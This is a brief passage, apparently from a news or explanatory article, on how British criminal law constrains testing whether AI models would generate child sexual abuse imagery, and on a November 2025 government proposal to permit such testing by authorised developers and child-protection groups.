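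No company can waive the criminal law, however. In Britain, a tester who checked whether a model would produce images of child sexual abuse could be committing a crime if it did. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection groups run such tests legally.
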